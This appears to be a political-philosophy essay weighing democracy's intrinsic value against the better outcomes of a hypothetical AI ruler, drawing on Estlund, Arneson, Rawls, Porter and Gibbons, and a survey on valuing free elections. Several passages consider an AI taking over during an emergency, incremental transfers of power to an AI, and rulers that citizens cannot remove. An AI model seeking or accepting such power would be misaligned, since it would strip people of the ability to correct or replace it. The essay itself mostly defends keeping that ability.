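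The majority's decision is also harder to defend than a person's decision to sell himself, because he gives away only his own freedom, while 80% of voters would be giving away everyone's. Even if Mill were wrong and people could sell themselves, they could not sell their neighbours. Majorities do bind minorities in other lasting ways, such as by going to war or adopting a constitution, but the losers can usually keep arguing and try to win the next vote. In this case, the majority would take away that vote too. A unanimous decision would remove the minority's objection, but not that of anyone born afterwards.

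## How much worse outcomes these values can justify accepting

If citizens keep the power to reject an AI's advice, they will sometimes reject good advice, and some people will die who would have lived under AI rule. The intrinsic arguments give reasons to accept some losses of this kind, but they do not establish how large a loss is too large.

Estlund thinks bad results can count against these arguments, although a democrat might reply that the arguments never relied on good results. He argues that people can lose political rights through incompetence, just as they can lose personal autonomy. Young children's interests matter as much as anyone's, but they have no vote, probably because they would vote worse than adults. Most people therefore already accept some threshold of competence for political power, and democrats have to explain why it should not be higher. A vote is also harder to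 defend than personal freedom. A woman who refuses medical advice mostly risks her own health, but her vote on speed limits helps set rules that the police will enforce against everyone else.

Estlund finds the same difficulty in several theories, including his own. Someone can agree with Kolodny that hierarchy is bad and still ask whether avoiding a mild one is worth giving up laws that are much more just. The same question applies to Estlund's requirement that political power be justifiable to all reasonable points of view. He sees two possible replies, which democrats can combine. They can say that equality matters more than the better decisions, or that democracy decides well enough to make the difference small. He doubts that the first reply is enough by itself. AI advice would strengthen the second, since it could improve a democracy's decisions without taking away anyone's vote.

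### Four views about the weight of democracy

*Reconsidering Nondemocratic Political Regimes* (Arneson 2019) defends pure instrumentalism, the view that a country should have whichever feasible system would have the best consequences, judged by impartial moral principles. On this view, even a government with miserable results would be right for Canada if every other system would do slightly worse. Steven Wall is similarly sceptical about political equality. He thinks its defenders must show that it matters in its own right, and not just because, for example, giving each person one vote happens to produce the best laws. *Why Egalitarian Distributive Justice Needs Equal Suffrage* (Li 2022) groups Wall with Ronald Dworkin and Estlund. All three deny that people's equal moral standing justifies an equal vote, but Dworkin and Estlund defend the equal vote on other grounds.

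Arneson supports instrumentalism with an example. Five strangers are roped together on a dangerous mountain. Three are experienced climbers, and the two beginners ask for an equal vote on the route because the decision affects everyone equally. Arneson thinks they have no right to one, since nobody has a right to take part in decisions if their participation makes the decisions worse and causes others serious, avoidable harm. He reaches the same conclusion when a mistake would mean only broken bones or an extra night in the cold, and when the descent lasts a lifetime. Denying the beginners a vote need not be paternalism, because the experienced climbers restrict the beginners' freedom for the sake of the others on the rope.

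The example fits human experts better than it fits an AI. In the test case, all five people are beginners, and a far better guide is giving them directions by radio. They can reach safety by following them without giving her control of the rope. She needs control only if the group votes not to listen, and then those who were outvoted have the strongest complaint.

In another of Arneson's examples, a boat full of refugees sinks near a beach, and only a few trained lifeguards know how to organise a rescue. The sunbathers on the beach have a duty to help, and they can do so effectively only by obeying the lifeguards, so they have a duty to obey. A defender of AI rule could use this argument, as well as Raz's, to connect competence with authority. But Arneson extends the conclusion to non-democratic government only where no democratic government would function well. If a parliament could pass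 the AI's measures, citizens could fulfil their duty by electing one that would pass them.

Pure instrumentalism is hardest to accept when the gain is small. If AI rule would save one more life a year than an AI-advised democracy, and the two were otherwise equally good, pure instrumentalism would require millions of people to give up political power permanently. Arneson could reply with his suggestion that voting may make people more public-spirited, so people in a democracy could have worse laws but better lives. Such indirect effects are a good reason to doubt that real cases are so simple, but they don't answer the objection if they are equal under both systems.

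Instrumentalists can also count equality as a good outcome. Arneson imagines a leader who has complete control of politics and uses it to keep all the other citizens equal to one another. He contrasts this with a version of mid-twentieth-century Northern Ireland where everyone can vote, but a stable Protestant majority passes laws that subordinate Catholics. Someone who values social equality might well prefer the first society. Kobayashi (2024), in *Social equality and the conditional justifiability of political inequality*, calls this an instrumentalist challenge from within. An AI that abolished a caste system would make this challenge stronger than Arneson's leader does, because on Kolodny's view the AI might not rank above anyone.

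At the other extreme, one could give democratic procedure absolute priority, so that no improvement in results would justify giving it up. Estlund doubts that many theorists believe this, but it resembles how people think about some other rights. Many would say that a court may not convict an innocent man even to prevent a riot that would kill two people. Rawls comes close to this position by giving the basic liberties, including political ones, strict priority over economic gains. But Estlund reads Rawls as defending fairly equal political influence mainly for its results, since Rawls feared that the rich would otherwise make unjust laws. A concern about results is a weaker reason against giving power to those who judge best.

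Giving citizens' equal say absolute priority is hardest to defend in a disaster. If an epidemic were about to kill a million citizens and parliament kept rejecting the only plan that would stop it, this view would forbid the AI to take over even for six months.

A threshold view gives democracy priority until its outcomes are too much worse than the alternative's. The best argument for this view is Estlund's comparison with personal autonomy, which implies that a people loses its claim to govern itself only if it both judges badly enough and would be improved enough by the alternative. A country that usually takes good advice and keeps nearly everyone safe might therefore never judge badly enough to justify AI rule, however much better the AI would govern. Christiano's limits on democratic authority similarly depend on specific wrongs, not on how much better the alternative would be.

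Estlund also notices a weakness in the comparison. When a democracy bans a dangerous drug for people's own good, it interferes with their choices, but they still have equal power over one another. Exceptions to personal freedom therefore do not prove that equal political power has exceptions too. Excluding children from voting is better evidence that it does.

A threshold theorist must also say where the threshold is. If 10,000 deaths a year justify AI rule and 9,999 do not, a single death decides whether a people governs itself. A vague threshold would make this less strange, but the theorist would still have to choose the period over which to count deaths. A loss of 2,000 lives a year might seem tolerable, but over fifty years it adds up to 100,000. The theorist has to say whether a people can lose its claim to govern itself through decades of moderately bad decisions or only through a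 catastrophe.

One approach is to weigh political equality directly against better results, without setting a threshold. This explains why someone might keep democracy even if it meant one more death a year, but suspend it to save a million lives. But on this approach, small benefits add up. If each citizen's share in self-government has some value, then in a large enough country those shares could together outweigh the deaths of everyone in a small village. By the same reasoning, the small benefits of slightly better roads could add up to outweigh everyone's vote.

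Weighing also requires people to agree how much democracy is worth compared with other goods. If voters decide this, a democratic procedure determines democracy's value, and if the AI decides, it judges the case for its own power. To compare results when people disagree about justice, Bennett (2017), in *Democracy and its relationship with the market*, proposes judging political systems by their tendency to make good decisions, assessed impartially between conceptions of justice. In practice this favours systems that promote decision-makers' knowledge and moral motivation. This makes results easier to compare, but weighing also requires a value for the equal say itself.

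### A country of ten million

How much loss democracy's intrinsic value can justify depends on who bears the loss, as an invented example shows. In a country of ten million people, AI rule would prevent 2,000 deaths a year that occur under a democracy without AI advice. Economists often value such a gain by what people would pay to avoid small risks. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of death, they would together pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. At that rate, the 2,000 deaths amount to a loss of $20 billion a year, or $2,000 per citizen. If a democracy advised by the same AI prevented 80% of those deaths, the loss would fall to $400 per citizen.

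| | Democracy without AI advice | Democracy with AI advice |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths a year that AI rule would prevent | 2,000 | 400 |
| Cost per citizen a year | $2,000 | $400 |
| Yearly risk to each citizen, if spread evenly | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 25,000 |
| Cost per member if all the deaths fall on a 5% minority | $40,000 | $8,000 |
| Yearly risk to each member of that minority | 1 in 250 | 1 in 1,250 |
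| Deaths over fifty years | 100,000 | 20,000 |

The second column shows the cost of leaving the final decision with voters. If the risk is spread evenly, plain weighing favours democracy as long as an equal say is worth more than about $1.10 a day to each citizen. That does not seem too much to pay for everything the intrinsic arguments describe.

The risk is much higher for members of the minority. Over fifty years, a member's chance of dying because the country did not have AI rule would be about 18% without AI advice and 4% with it. The deaths that remain with AI advice may well be concentrated in a minority, because they result from voters rejecting good advice. Voters have most reason to accept measures that protect themselves, so they would more often reject measures that help prisoners, migrants or a remote region. AI advice could therefore greatly reduce the average loss while increasing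 the share of it that falls on unpopular people.

The losses from a lasting gap in outcomes add up over time, and economic losses compound. If AI rule raised annual growth from 1.5% to 2%, the country would be about 28% richer after fifty years than it would have been otherwise, and about 63% richer after a century. These figures assume that the gap stays the same, but it might shrink if voters learned to trust good advice, or grow if the AI improved faster than they did. The size of the loss also depends heavily on how much we discount the future. At 3% a year, a death fifty years from now counts for less than a quarter of a death today. Economists have reasons to discount money, since people may be richer later, but treating a person's life as less important because she was born later is much harder to justify.

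Money is also an incomplete measure of the loss. The $10 million figure comes from what people would pay to avoid small risks, and few people would accept that sum in return for certain death. It gives the same value to a death in a storm as to the death of an innocent man in prison, though the second is also an injustice. The majority could compensate the minority with $8,000 a year each, but this would do nothing for those who died. The calculation shows only how valuable democracy would have to be to justify the loss, not how valuable it is.

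### What people would trade for free elections

One way to estimate the value of democracy is to measure what people would give up for it. Adserà, Arenas and Boix (2023), in *Estimating the value of democracy relative to other institutional and economic outcomes*, surveyed about 2,000 people online in each of Brazil, France and the United States in late 2021 and early 2022. Each participant saw seven pairs of imaginary societies, chose one from each pair, and rated both from 0 to 10. The societies differed at random in six ways: the participant's own income, average income, free elections, public health insurance, whether effort or connections mattered more for getting ahead, and inequality. This method, called a conjoint experiment, lets researchers estimate how much each feature matters to people without asking directly, which may also make it easier for people to admit to undemocratic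 views.

Free elections had the largest effect, raising the chance that a participant would choose a society by about 40 percentage points in Brazil and France and more than 50 in the United States. Adserà and colleagues used the ratings to estimate how much extra income would make up for losing a feature.

| Extra personal income needed to give up | Brazil | France | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
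| Free elections | 168% of average income | 236% | 219% |
| Public health insurance | 65% | 200% | 54% |
| A society where effort matters more than connections | 15% | 55% | 40% |

Someone on an average income would therefore need roughly triple that income to accept a society without free elections. Adjusted for price differences, the extra income is about $26,000 a year in Brazil, $117,000 in France and $158,000 in the United States, far more than the $400 in the example. But these figures are extrapolations, because the personal incomes on offer ranged only from 0.8 to 1.25 times the average.

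When two societies differed only in whether they had free elections, the model predicted that about 75% of participants would prefer the democratic one. For higher incomes alone to persuade a majority to choose the society without free elections, personal and average incomes would have to rise by about 400% in Brazil and France, and about 500% in the United States. In France, a slight majority would choose a society without elections even without higher incomes if it offered public health insurance and rewarded effort while the democratic society did neither. This matters for AI rule because its benefits might include better health care and fairer treatment as well as higher incomes.

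People also seem to be more tolerant of smaller losses of democracy. Adserà and colleagues discuss experiments in which voters choosing between candidates often accept one who endorses undemocratic practices. They think their own results differ because those experiments involved minor or ambiguous violations, while theirs involved the complete loss of free elections. If so, citizens who would firmly reject AI rule might still accept a series of small transfers of power to an AI.

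These preferences do not settle how much democracy matters morally. For one thing, people may value elections for their results. The survey did not say what kind of government would replace an elected one, and many participants may have imagined a dictator who would imprison his critics. Their answers would then partly reflect fear of bad government, which is not an intrinsic reason to value democracy and would not apply to the AI in the test case.

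People can also strongly prefer something unjust. Slave owners would have demanded a great deal of money to free their slaves, but that gave them no claim to keep anyone enslaved. The three-quarters who prefer democracy also cannot accept worse outcomes on everybody else's behalf. If each citizen would gladly pay $400 a year to keep an equal say, that is a good reason to let those citizens bear the cost themselves, but a much weaker reason to impose it on somebody else.

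### Who has to pay

Worse outcomes are easiest to justify when everyone affected is an adult who consents to them. People accept risks for things they value, such as living near their families instead of near a better hospital. If all citizens understood that keeping the final decision would add 1 in 25,000 to their yearly risk of death, and all preferred to keep it, none of them would seem to have grounds for complaint.

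But citizens seldom all agree. Suppose a woman with a rare disease votes to follow the AI's advice on screening, the majority rejects it, and she dies. Her equal say gave her a reason to accept many decisions she disliked, because she could expect others to accept decisions that went her way. This reason is weaker if the same group always bears the loss, and Arneson would say that the majority had no right to impose such a harm on her by deciding badly. The majority can reply that she too had the benefit of living as an equal among people who governed themselves. That benefit may justify a small increase in her taxes, but it much less convincingly justifies a 1 in 250 chance of dying each year.

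Children gain less than adults do from adults having an equal say in government, and they cannot consent to the worse outcomes that result. They may come to value self-government later, but only if they survive. Adults also have power over children largely because adults judge better. An adult who justifies her power this way, but ignores an AI that judges children's health much better than she does, accepts that better judgment justifies power only when it gives power to her.

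Foreigners have even less reason to accept harm from another country's democracy. Suppose voters build a dam despite an AI's warning that it is unsafe, and a flood kills people across the border. The victims had no vote and no share in the country's self-government. They would have a weaker complaint if the voters had only refused to send aid, since people usually have stronger duties not to harm foreigners than to help them. But AI rule would not necessarily treat foreigners better, because the AI in the test case is better by standards that citizens share, and those standards might give foreigners little weight.

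A democracy could respond to these complaints and still keep the power to recall or replace the AI. It could require a two-thirds majority to reject the AI's recommendations on children's health, or let courts suspend a project when the AI predicts it will cause deaths abroad. Such rules would limit the present majority's power, as constitutional rights do, but citizens could still change them. The rules are easiest to justify when the people who would suffer from a mistake cannot vote.

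Anyone who appeals to the interests of future people has to count their reasons both for and against AI rule. They would inherit the debts, pollution and lost growth that result from bad decisions today, so they might wish their grandparents had listened to the AI. But if their grandparents had installed an AI ruler, they would have inherited a government they could not remove.

### Existential risk

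The interests of future people matter most when their existence is at stake. Porter and Gibbons argue in *Existential Risk and Equal Political Liberty* that existential risk gives people a significant reason not to treat democracy as a requirement of justice. They define existential risk as the risk of a catastrophe, such as human extinction or irreversible worldwide oppression, that would permanently destroy humanity's ability to develop and use Rawls's two moral powers. They cite the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that the total risk over the next century is about 1 in 6. Their argument uses Rawls's thought experiment of choosing principles without knowing one's place in society.

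1. The people choosing do not know which generation they belong to, so they would want every earlier generation to have followed principles that helped to prevent such a catastrophe.
2. Democracies are poorly placed to deal with distant, improbable and complex dangers, because voters know little about them, often reason badly about politics, and elect politicians who have reason to favour quick benefits.
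3. Some non-democratic system that respected all the other basic liberties might do better, and nobody yet knows which system would do best.
4. So the people choosing have a significant reason not to require democracy, and to permit experiments with other systems.

The first step is persuasive even for someone who thinks basic liberties matter more than wealth. Porter and Gibbons point out that Rawls placed basic needs before equal liberties, because people cannot make use of liberties without food, safety and other necessities. He also allowed a society to restrict a liberty if doing so better protected the other liberties of the people who had less of it. So a citizen might reasonably give up some political power for a better chance of staying alive.

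Porter and Gibbons consider whether reform could make democracy good enough. A country could appoint an official to speak for future generations, reserve seats in parliament for young people, or add a chamber of randomly selected citizens. They think such reforms might make voters and politicians care more about the future without making them understand it better. AI advice would address their ignorance more directly. A politician would still have an incentive to ignore a danger that might never arise during her career, but voters could more easily hold her responsible if the AI had warned her publicly.

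The third step is true but proves less than it may seem to, because nobody can be sure that any system, democratic or not, always keeps existential risk as low as possible. Porter and Gibbons compare democracy to a racehorse with three legs in casts, which we have reason to doubt will win even if we haven't seen the other horses. But we have seen some of the other horses, and many were in worse condition. Porter and Gibbons reply that most existing non-democracies are authoritarian, so they show little about untried liberal alternatives. This gives us a reason to be open to new systems but doesn't show that one of them would be safer. Porter and Gibbons don't claim that it does, and they leave open whether other considerations, such as self-respect, outweigh the reason they have found.

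Their argument gives little support to AI rule. People must be able to stop a political experiment if it goes badly, and citizens could not stop an AI ruler. If such rulers governed badly everywhere and nobody could ever remove them, the result could be an existential catastrophe by Porter and Gibbons's definition. In the test case, the AI is assumed to have no hidden aims, but an argument about existential risk must account for even a small chance of disaster. An AI with a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year would still have about a 74% chance of going thirty years without one.

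The argument works better for an AI delegate with a narrow task. A country could let an AI run its disease surveillance for ten years and compare the results with those of its neighbours. If the AI missed outbreaks that the neighbours' systems had caught, parliament could replace it.
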